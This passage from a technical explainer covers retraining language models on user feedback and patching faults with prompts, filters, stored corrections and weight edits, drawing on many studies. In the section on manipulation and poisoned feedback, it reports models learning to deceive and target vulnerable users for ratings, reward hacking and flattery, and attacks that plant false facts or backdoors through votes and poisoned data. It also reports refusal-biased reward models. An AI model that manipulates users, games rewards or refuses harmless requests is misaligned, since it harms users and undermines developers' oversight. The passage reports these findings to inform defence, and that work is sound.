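Better testing can be worth its price for the same reason. If spending another $5,000 per release on tests lowered the chance of that regression from 20% to 5%, the effective cost would fall from $80,000 to $62,500. The best interval would then be 35 days, and the developer would save about $460 a day. Estimating *q* requires a way to measure regressions before release, such as a replay test.

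Fixes within a batch can also interfere with each other. Training the assistant to ask about ambiguous dates may conflict with training it to ask fewer questions. The number of possible conflicts grows with the square of the batch: 40 days of faults make 160 fixes and about 12,700 pairs. If the average pair causes *s* dollars of damage, the best interval becomes

*T* = √(2*K*/(*ac* + *sa*²)).

If one pair in 1,000 conflicts and a conflict costs $5,000, *s* is $5 and the best interval falls from 40 days to about 30. The risk that any release causes a regression is a reason to release less often, but the risk of conflicts between fixes is a reason to put fewer fixes in each release. A team should be able to tell which problem is greater from its records of past releases, provided they include batches of different sizes.

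Very small batches produce noisy updates. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a batch a quarter of the size makes the update about twice as noisy. Retraining on too little data can also make a model worse. In Dasari's tests on loan defaults, a model that learned from every new example was 71.5% accurate. Adding scheduled full retrains lowered its accuracy to 70.2%, because each retrain used a small set of recent data and discarded some of what the model had already learned. If a rare fault produces two usable corrections a day and the model needs 100 to change reliably, the developer must wait 50 days or write more examples by hand.

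Waiting longer brings in more feedback, but some of it goes out of date. A written correction usually stays valid, since 03/04 on the bookkeeper's invoice will still mean 3 April next year. A thumbs-down on a long answer is much less useful once a newer version writes short ones. Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive to this because each reward applies to an answer that the old model wrote and the new one might never produce. Cursor limits the problem by retraining its coding model about every five hours.

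Few developers can work that fast. If training and testing take *d* days after the batch closes, every fault waits *d* days longer, which adds *acd* to the daily cost without changing the best interval. In the original example, two weeks of preparation add $1,400 a day. If preparation takes longer than the interval, the developer also can't keep to the schedule. In Dasari's simulations, retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520, and since only one retrain could run at a time, the system skipped every other one and completed about 10 of the planned 20. A developer could prepare two versions at once, but the later one would be trained on complaints about a model that the earlier one was about to replace.

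## Experiments on training models with user feedback

A retraining schedule only helps if each new version is better than the last. Researchers who trained models on user feedback have often found that the new version was worse, sometimes because the feedback was unclear and sometimes because users had praised the model when it had failed.

### Rewriting answers that drew complaints

One way to use a complaint is to write a better answer to the original request and fine-tune the model on it. Liu and colleagues tried this with sets of 20,000 conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one version they gave it both the request and the complaint, and in another only the request. For comparison, they also had it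 answer requests chosen at random.

They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. The table shows the WildChat results on two tests, both scored by a model judge. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer requests from real users. Higher scores are better.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
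|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Much of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on its answers to random requests also helped. Using the complaints raised scores further on short questions but lowered them on long ones, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. Training on the LMSYS conversations gave the same result on long requests, but on short questions only Vicuna gained from the complaints.

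Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests mostly state what the user wants, and that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at wishes users haven't expressed. In the pasta example, the rewritten answer would be a vegan recipe even though the request never mentioned veganism, and a model trained on it might then give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such feedback is not too noisy to be useful. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with it and 70% without it, and the smaller model 53% and 26%. Even vague feedback helped the smaller model in a further run of their planted-error test, with 400 errors. It repaired 49% without feedback, 60% when the feedback said only that something was wrong, 66% when it named the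 problem, and 81% when it explained the fix.

However, the judge model that had missed many repairs of planted errors did even worse on real conversations. When only the revision made with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It tended to favour stylistic changes. A developer who filtered a training batch with such a judge could therefore discard many of the most useful corrections.

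These percentages are rough, because the model that decided whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers but did not train a model on them, so their results show that complaints contain useful information, but not that training on it would avoid the losses on long requests.

### Turning reactions into a reward signal

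Developers can also use reactions to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is and supplies the reward for training another model. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort users' reactions in WildChat into five levels, from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. After discarding the unclear middle level and numbering the others 1 to 4, they had about 186,000 labelled answers.

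The reward model estimates the probability that a user's reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. An answer's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

The amount of feedback found in a log depends heavily on how feedback is defined. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, Peng and colleagues found that 82% expressed no feedback, 17% expressed negative feedback and 1% expressed positive feedback. Liu and colleagues used a broader definition that includes rephrased requests, and found feedback in 165 of 179 later messages from 34 WildChat conversations. The broader definition gives a developer many more examples, but each one is less likely to reflect the quality of the answer.

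Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 requests with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the other. When the pairs came from answers written before training began, the model's average score on six tests rose only from 58.1 to 58.6. When the model wrote new answers throughout training, the average rose to 62.6. The second method also chose each pair from eight answers instead of four, so fresh answers may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result supports the concern that feedback on an old model's answers becomes less useful as the model changes.

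With the number of examples held constant, reward models trained on reactions from ten times as many users also did consistently better. This is a reason to limit how many examples one person can contribute to a batch, even when nobody is acting in bad faith.

Some users had complained when a model correctly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues used a filter to correct 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the dataset. On a test of whether the reward model prefers a refusal when a request is harmful, it scored 90.4% with the corrections and 28.5% without them. A filter can therefore have a large effect even when it changes few examples.

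But the correction lowered the score on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should rank above the refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%. A developer who adds a filter like this should test both kinds of request, because a reward model that scores refusals too highly will train an assistant to refuse ordinary users' harmless requests.

### Separating requirements from preferences

One message can contain a correction, a personal preference and an unrelated request. Suppose the bookkeeper in Leeds had written, "This is 3 April. Put the date in bold, and draft a reminder to the client." Every correct answer to the original question must give 3 April, but it does not have to use bold, and the reminder is a new task.

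*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method, SLIFT, that treats these parts separately. A language model splits the message into single points and compares each one with the original task, without looking at the answer. It labels a point Fix if every valid answer must satisfy it, and Spec if the point is compatible with the task but a valid answer could leave it out. Everything else is Null, including new requests and remarks too vague to act on. In the example, the date is Fix, the bold type is Spec and the reminder is Null.

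SLIFT then trains two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The Generalist adapter learns only from the Fix points. For each position in the logged answer, the frozen model calculates the probabilities of the next word twice, once with the Fix points in the prompt (*H*) and once without them (*B*). The Generalist never sees the Fix points, and training adjusts its own probabilities (*G*) to reduce

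KL(*G* ‖ *H*) + 0.5 × KL(*G* ‖ *B*),

averaged over the answer. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term teaches the Generalist to behave as though it had seen the requirements, and the second keeps it close to the original model, so that fixing a date doesn't also change the tone.

The Specialist adapter learns from the Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either keeps the answer or gives brief guidance for one revision. During training, a Spec point counts only if something in the request or the answer makes it relevant. It isn't enough that one user asked for bold type. Null points don't train either adapter towards anything new.

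Li and colleagues tested SLIFT on simulated feedback from the MemoryBench benchmark and on 15,000 of the real reactions that Peng and colleagues had collected. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SDPO, which resembles the Generalist's method and uses the whole feedback message. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B. They evaluated the model trained on real feedback with IFEval, which checks whether it follows precise instructions; AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with reference answers; and MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

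| Method | MemoryBench (simulated feedback) | IFEval (real feedback) | AlpacaEval (real feedback) | MMLU-Pro (real feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.2 | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.6 | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| SLIFT, both adapters | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

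Training on real feedback with any of the three standard methods made the model worse. The same happened with a second model, Ministral3-14B. SLIFT improved on the untrained model except on MMLU-Pro, where it made almost no difference.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning and DPO isn't entirely fair. Li and colleagues trained those models with a learning rate 25 times as high as SLIFT's and for up to eight passes through the data instead of two, which could have caused some of their losses. But SDPO used a lower learning rate than SLIFT and lost the most. SDPO also closely resembles the Generalist, so the gap between the two is the best evidence that selecting the right parts of a message helps, although the Generalist's second term may also have contributed to it.

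Li and colleagues then removed parts of SLIFT one at a time, using Ministral3-14B. The full method scored 53.2 on MemoryBench, against 49.8 for the untrained model. The score fell to 50.7 when the labelling model couldn't see the original task, to 51.1 when both Fix and Spec points went to the Generalist, and to 51.4 without the Specialist. When the Specialist's training examples never included a decision to keep the answer, the IFEval score dropped from 69.7 to 57.6, well below the untrained model's 65.9, because a model that learns only from answers that needed changing will also change answers that were already right.

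In the real feedback, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. A developer who trained on every message in full would therefore change the model's default behaviour mostly in response to preferences and remarks that support no change. These labels also contain mistakes. A second model that checked them agreed with 83% to 85% in each category.

### What simulated users get wrong

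SLIFT's gains on MemoryBench come from simulated users, who are unusually good at giving feedback. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines 11 public datasets and uses a language model to play the user. Where a task has a reference answer, software scores the model's answer against it and turns the score into feedback. For open-ended tasks, the simulated user gets any marking criteria the dataset supplies. A real bookkeeper has no such criteria and may not notice that the date is wrong.

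Li and colleagues compared simulated and real feedback by having a model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant to the answer, supported by it, specific and possible to act on. The simulated feedback met all four conditions for 97.0% of tasks, and the real feedback for 50.4%. Adjusting for the mix of tasks raised the real figure only to 54.0%. Feedback in ordinary logs would probably meet all four even less often, because Peng and colleagues had already removed unclear reactions from the real feedback dataset.

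Ai and colleagues compared their simulated comments with human-written ones, and annotators had difficulty telling the two apart. This shows that the wording is realistic, but not that real users would notice the same errors or report them.

The benchmark also tests systems that store past feedback and look it up later instead of changing the weights. Three systems designed for this purpose did not consistently beat a plain search through old conversations. On tasks with short requests and long answers, the model did better with no memory. So storing feedback doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well, even when the feedback is clear and well informed.

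### A model trained every night

Most experiments train a model only once or twice, so they can miss damage that builds up slowly. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran 127 simulated deployments lasting from six days to a year. Each used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted, plus recent examples from earlier nights.

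Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model must find and buy a product that matches a request. Kongsilp changed the judge between runs but kept the tasks and training budget the same. One judge had access to the true outcome, which a deployed system usually lacks. Another followed the user's stated verdict. In other runs the model judged its own work, with or without the user's words. Kongsilp also built a separate reader, a small frozen model that was given the request and the user's reaction but not what the shopping model had done.

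The table gives scores out of 100 on new tasks after 14 days, averaged over four or five runs each. The plain users gave simple reactions to the outcome. The realistic users could also be vague, settle for a poor result, or thank the assistant politely and leave.

| Judge | Users | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 |
| User's stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 |
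| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 |
| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined, so a one-week test would have made self-judging look successful. Those that judged themselves without the user's words averaged 55 on day 7 and 27 on day 14. In a longer experiment, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at 52 around day 6, were back at their starting level of 15 by day 14, and finished the year at 5. The one model that learned from true outcomes for a year stayed between 55 and 64 after its first two weeks. Three other adapter designs, including two that froze earlier learning, also failed to prevent the decline.

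Realistic users caused a different failure. In one case the model bought nothing, but the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Version 2 of the reader gave this reaction its highest score, so the model trained on the failed attempt. Three of the five runs with this version fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth, which had learned from one give-up on the first night, scored 0.

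Those four runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the runs that used true outcomes. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but version 1 had even fewer and most of its runs kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would separate the effect of having few lessons from the effect of the reader.

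Among the 97 two-week WebShop runs that learned from at least one attempt, those that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. It was still −0.61 without the runs judged by true outcomes, but among the self-judging runs alone, the share of failures only weakly predicted the score. The correlation doesn't prove that learning from failures caused the decline, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from.

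The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night. Six of those seven finished at 3 or below, and none of the other 13 did. These runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so one bad example made up a large part of the training. A single mistake matters much less in a batch of thousands of examples, but the result is a good reason to check small batches by hand.

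Models also learn and forget easily in WebShop. Nearly all the improvement came from completing purchases. Models bought something on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of learning from true outcomes, but the quality of what they bought hardly changed. A larger model that already completes its tasks might respond quite differently to the training.

### Why customers thanked the agent for failures

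The WebShop users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also tested the models on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change bookings or orders. Success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to cancel every upcoming flight, then thanked it and said, "That is all I needed," although the agent had not finished the job.

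Version 3 of the reader correctly interpreted such thanks as satisfaction, but the customers didn't know that the agent had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail. As a result, 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted as lessons were failures. Reading tone more accurately can't solve this, because customers' reactions don't reflect mistakes they don't know about.

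The models' high failure rate made the problem worse. In a test before training, the reader accepted 50% of the successful retail conversations and only 6% of the failed ones. But if the agent succeeds at one retail task in ten, 100 conversations would produce five accepted successes and about five accepted failures, so about half the lessons would be wrong. A filter that works for a capable model can therefore fail for a weak one, or for a capable model's hardest tasks.

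On airline tasks, the reader accepted 30% of the failed conversations but only 6% of the successful ones. In some of these tasks the agent should refuse the request, and customers may be less likely to thank an agent that correctly refuses. Complaints about valid refusals in WildChat show a similar bias.

After 30 days of learning from customer reactions, the larger model's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered it, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the lessons from true outcomes came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. With this training, its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. This is weak evidence about the cause, because there were only three runs and no untrained model for comparison, but it suggests that a developer should balance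 a batch across tasks as well as remove wrong examples.

If the bookkeeper gives the assistant a thumbs-up shortly after it states a due date, that is weak evidence that the date is right, since the bookkeeper may not have checked the invoice. The supplier accepting the payment as on time is better evidence, but it comes weeks later. Where no such check exists, the developer can have an expert verify a sample of the praised answers before training on the rest.

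All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and their politeness may differ from that of real customers. Kongsilp also wrote the WebShop users' behaviour and developed version 3 after seeing version 2 fail with them. Its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of the failures. The error rate on polite give-ups is therefore likely to be higher than 1.0% with real users.

### Manipulation and poisoned feedback

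Users may thank an agent for a failure by mistake, but training on their ratings can also teach a model to cause such mistakes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who could be influenced that way. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

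The experiment used older models, and because its users were simulated, it can't show how many real people would respond to the same tactics. But Sharma and colleagues found that real users gave more thumbs-up than average to conversations that might weaken their judgement, which suggests that the incentive exists outside simulations. Less extreme side effects of imperfect rewards have appeared in products, including the flattering GPT-4o update and reward hacking in Cursor's coding model.

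Average ratings won't reveal this kind of behaviour, and a small manual review may miss it. If the model misbehaves only with 2% of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will see two of theirs on average, and has a 13% chance of seeing none. The developer should deliberately include in the review conversations with people who may be vulnerable, such as users who are in distress or who ask the model to make a personal decision for them.

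Williams and colleagues found that filtering the training data with another model worked as a defence in some settings but backfired in others. Some models learned subtler manipulation that the filter didn't catch. A developer needs a test that isn't used in training, because a model can learn to satisfy any check that determines its reward.

Some users may also try to change the model on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed that one user could plant false information in a model just by sending prompts and voting on answers, when the model later trained on those votes. The model then repeated it to other users. The same approach could introduce security flaws into code the model wrote.

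Limiting the influence of each account makes such an attack harder, though an attacker may control many accounts. It is more important to treat votes as evidence about preferences, not facts. If an upvoted answer contains a factual claim that the model would not normally make, the developer should confirm it from an independent source before adding the answer to the batch. The developer should also run security tests on upvoted code for the same reason.

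*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in small models, poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, once the researchers added clean, contrasting data. A suspicious group of examples can therefore seem harmless when tested separately, so the developer has to test the model trained on the whole batch.

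Even that test can miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the conditions that trigger it. Developers should therefore record which account each example came from and keep the checkpoint from before training. If they later discover an attack, they can return to that checkpoint, remove all examples from the attacker's account from the data, and train again.

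## Experiments on patches: prompts, filters, retrieved corrections and edited weights

Retraining is slow and a bad batch can make a model worse, so developers need other ways to correct a fault that can't wait for the next version. They can add a line to the system prompt, filter out bad requests or answers, store a correction and retrieve it when a similar question comes up, or edit the weights directly. A good patch fixes the fault, works when the question is reworded, leaves unrelated answers unchanged, and keeps working as more patches are added.

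Suppose a shop's support assistant tells customers they can return opened headphones within 30 days. The shop recently cut the period to 14 days for opened electronics and kept 30 days for everything else, but it had trained the assistant on older conversations. (If the mistake came from an outdated refunds page, correcting the page would be enough.) Engineers can test any patch with a few questions. The assistant should give the 14-day limit to someone who asks about opened headphones, or about earbuds that came out of the box three weeks ago, and still say 30 days to someone who asks about unopened headphones or a jumper.

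### A line in the system prompt

A new line in the system prompt applies to every conversation. The engineers could write, "Customers have 14 days to return opened electronics and 30 days to return anything else." The model can usually infer that earbuds are electronics.

However, models don't always follow such lines. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) replayed five past mistakes by AI agents in a personal repository, with and without the fix for each. A written rule about estimating run times made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose estimates were at least double the actual time in two of three runs both with and without the rule. An automatic check worked better. Without it, the newer Sonnet 5.5 left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs. With it, the model left none in the two runs that attempted the task. These samples are tiny, but the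 paper also cites a larger study, *ContextCov*, in which turning instructions into automatic checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

A model can also follow a new instruction and do worse as a result. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a spreadsheet agent whose test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58 after someone added an instruction to write a best estimate instead of leaving a value empty. The agent then put guesses in cells that were supposed to be empty.

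*Trace2Skill* (2026) added patches to an agent's instructions one after another and counted how many tasks each one fixed and broke. One patch fixed 57 tasks and broke 21, while another fixed 26 and broke 46. The patches mostly fixed tasks related to their purpose and mostly broke unrelated ones. Engineers who retest only the reported fault will therefore miss much of the harm a patch does.

### When instructions pile up

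The refund rule may be the fortieth line in the shop's prompt. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models between one and 20 instructions at a time, such as "use fewer than 50 words" or "cite a year". With one instruction, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

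This exaggerates the problem for a carefully written prompt, because Anand and Chattaraj chose the instructions at random, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs were impossible to satisfy together. A random set of 20 instructions would contain about 12 of those 15 pairs. But some compatible pairs also failed together more often than their separate results would predict. Having another model reorganise the list and settle conflicts raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini's by 3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet's.

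*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) counted only answers that obeyed every rule. The five models tested did this in 59% to 94% of answers with 10 rules, 9% to 31% with 40, and at most 2% with 80. This measure is strict, since a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would obey all 80 in only 1.7% of answers. The decline is slower when researchers count each instruction separately. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test of 20 models in which the best followed 68% of 500 instructions.

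The number of instructions that apply to the same answer probably matters more than the length of the prompt. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) tested whether agents followed one target instruction in files of 25 to 500 lines, and reported no significant effect of length, order or conflicting instructions across 1,650 sessions. A refund rule that applies only when someone asks about returns should therefore do less damage than a rule about the wording of every answer.

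Teams rarely delete old instructions. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked the instruction files for coding agents in 1,867 software projects and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its life. Two thirds of the deleted instructions were lost when somebody removed at least three quarters of a file at once, and the files then grew back. Chakrabarti argues that people keep old lines because they no longer know why the lines are there. In an experiment, AI models maintained prompts for 51 rounds. Prompts without explanatory notes grew to about three times the size of a reference prompt, while those with a note explaining why each line was there ended only 1.4% larger than the reference and worked equally well.

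Another way to control growth is to retest old patches after each new model version. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed past mistakes on Sonnet 5.5, three of the four testable mistakes did not recur even without their fixes, but only one of those three actually tested whether a written rule was still needed. The 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. But removing one line at a time can mislead, because two lines that cover the same fault will each look unnecessary while the other is there.

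### A filter on requests or answers

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a filter gives the request or answer a risk score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A filter can also match a simple pattern. For example, the shop could block any answer that mentions both headphones and "30 days", and show the customer a link to the refunds page instead.

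That pattern would block a correct answer about unopened headphones and miss a wrong one that said "a month". Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's filter on dangerous commands made both kinds of mistake, blocking a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command and missing a forbidden command that included an extra option.

A language model can filter by meaning instead. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a small model that takes its policy as a written yes-or-no question. The shop could ask whether an answer lets a customer return opened electronics after more than 14 days, and could change the filter by rewriting the question. *SafeVision* (2025) similarly uses written definitions and a few text examples to extend an image filter to new kinds of content.

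Filters can also learn from a handful of reports without retraining. In *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns reported mistakes into short written rules, and the system gives the filter the relevant rules with each new case. When similar cases need different decisions, the model writes narrower rules. A broad rule takes effect only once enough evidence supports it. If *s* later cases agree with the rule and *c* contradict it, the rule's confidence score is a low percentile of a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. At the 5th percentile, for example, a rule with no cases against it scores 0.22 after one case in favour and 0.76 after ten.

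Kim and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks about privacy and harmful requests. The average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is lowered by missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.818 for the unchanged filter to 0.962. When they made 20% of the reported labels wrong, the filter still reached 0.917, but only 0.854 if broad rules took effect without enough evidence. The simulation reported every mistake at the end of each day, whereas far fewer would be reported in real use.

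*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) points out that a new form of attack may match none of the existing written rules, and that stored examples often fail to cover variants. Its system instead retrains the filter on failures in live traffic. But retraining a filter on a new threat can weaken its detection of old ones, so *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) trains a separate small filter for each new threat and leaves the others unchanged.

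### A correction stored and retrieved

A developer can also store corrections outside the prompt and add one only when a user's question resembles the one that was corrected. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) did this with GPT-3, which sometimes took "What word is similar to good?" as a request for a word that sounds like "good". The system stored the user's clarification and added it to the prompt for similar questions. An earlier system from the same group, described in *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), improved results by up to 30 points when it repaired errors with feedback, but by at most 7 points on new cases.

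The shop could store a note with the 14-day rule, its start date and the condition that the goods are opened electronics. The search has to return this note for the earbuds but not for the jumper. If the note leaves out the condition, the assistant may refuse refunds that customers are entitled to. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of such risks, includes an agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels and then offers them to customers who signed for their goods.

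Stored lessons don't always keep working. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that had repaired a mistake and stored the lesson succeeded again 76.9% of the time when the task came up a second time and 67.3% of the time when it came up a third. An agent that had succeeded on a retry without storing a lesson did so again 52.4% and 42.9% of the time.

A memory store can also get worse as it grows. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that a model that repeatedly merged lessons from 15 tasks produced overgeneral lessons at about five times the rate of a model that wrote separate lessons for each task. Merging tends to remove the conditions that limit when a lesson applies. *After the Fix* (2026) recommends comparing a corrected memory with no memory at all, because the correction may only undo harm that the memory caused.

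Removing a bad note requires editing the store itself. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), retracting a wrong claim in conversation lowered one agent's failure rate on later related questions only from 36.3% to 33.6%, while editing its notes lowered the rate to 30.3%.

### A direct edit to the weights

Weight editing aims to change one fact in a model without retraining it. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. To use it on the refund rule, engineers would first look for the layer where the model retrieves the fact. They run the model on "The return period for opened electronics is" and save its internal signals. They run it again with noise added to the words "opened electronics", so that it no longer outputs "30 days", and restore the saved signals one place at a time. If restoring a signal brings back "30 days", that part of the model probably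 helps retrieve the fact. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the strongest effects were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

ROME then treats one matrix in that layer, *W*, as a lookup table. The signal for "opened electronics", *k*, goes in, and *Wk* comes out, which later layers turn into "30 days". The engineers search for an output *v* that makes the model answer "14 days" instead. They replace *W* with

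*W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*),

where *C* summarises the signals that ordinary text sends into this matrix. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, and *C* keeps the change small for other common signals. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, calculates changes for many facts at once and spreads them over several layers.

Early tests of such methods reported success rates of about 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that those tests were too easy. The tests gave the model the correct earlier words as it answered, and cut off its answer at the length of the correct one. This hid mistakes such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", where the correct answer was "April 1st". The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8b on questions it originally got wrong. FT-M is a simpler method that fine-tunes a small part of the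 model.

| Method | One edit, old test | One edit, realistic test | Reworded question, realistic test | After 1,000 edits, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 57.0% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 57.6% | 22.9% |

A single edit therefore works fairly often, and the main problem arises as edits accumulate. The last column shows results for edits made one at a time. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 together, but still succeeded less than 30% of the time. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), MEMIT edits damaged the older GPT2-XL slowly at first, then the model collapsed after about 1,400 edits. With the original version of ROME, one edit sometimes disabled a model, a fault that *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) largely fixed.

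In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also tested newer methods, including AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge. They compared these methods with SCR, which stores facts as text and retrieves them. These are the percentages of correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model after a long series of edits.

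| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that build on the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

The last column matters for the customer with the earbuds, because the model has to work out that three weeks is longer than 14 days. AlphaEdit hardly improved on the unedited model in that column. But it preserved mathematical reasoning after 100 edits, while ROME's accuracy fell almost to zero. SCR did better on all four measures, though retrieval slows down each answer, unlike a weight edit.

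Ren and colleagues suggest that edits spread because some of a model's internal signals normally vary very little, so a small change to the weights can shift them a lot relative to their usual variation. Larger relative shifts went with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but AlphaEdit showed no clear link, so this explanation is incomplete.

An edit that appears to work may not have taught the model the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on negated questions and concluded that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts. An assistant with such an edit might answer "14 days" to any question that mentions opened electronics, including one about which period does not apply.

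Developers can avoid permanent changes by adjusting a model's internal signals as it runs, but this can do similar damage. *PatchBench* (2026) found that one such method lowered Llama 8B's score by only 0.07 points on a general knowledge test, but by 26.3 points on harmless requests close to the patched fault. The general test alone would have missed nearly all of this harm, which is why the shop's test questions include unopened headphones. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, report better results from a learned prefix, a short string of numbers placed before the model's input. It made answers about as safe as those of a better-aligned model and is easy to remove, but producing it requires training.

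### Which patches suit an emergency

| Patch | Speed | Scope | Side effects | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt line | Minutes | Every conversation, including most rewordings | Can change unrelated answers and weaken other instructions | Delete the line |
| Filter | Hours for a pattern or written question, longer if it needs training | Whatever the filter recognises | Blocks some good answers | Switch it off |
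| Retrieved correction | Minutes, if the search system exists | Questions that the search matches to the note | The model may apply it to the wrong cases; answers take longer | Delete the note and any summary that includes it |
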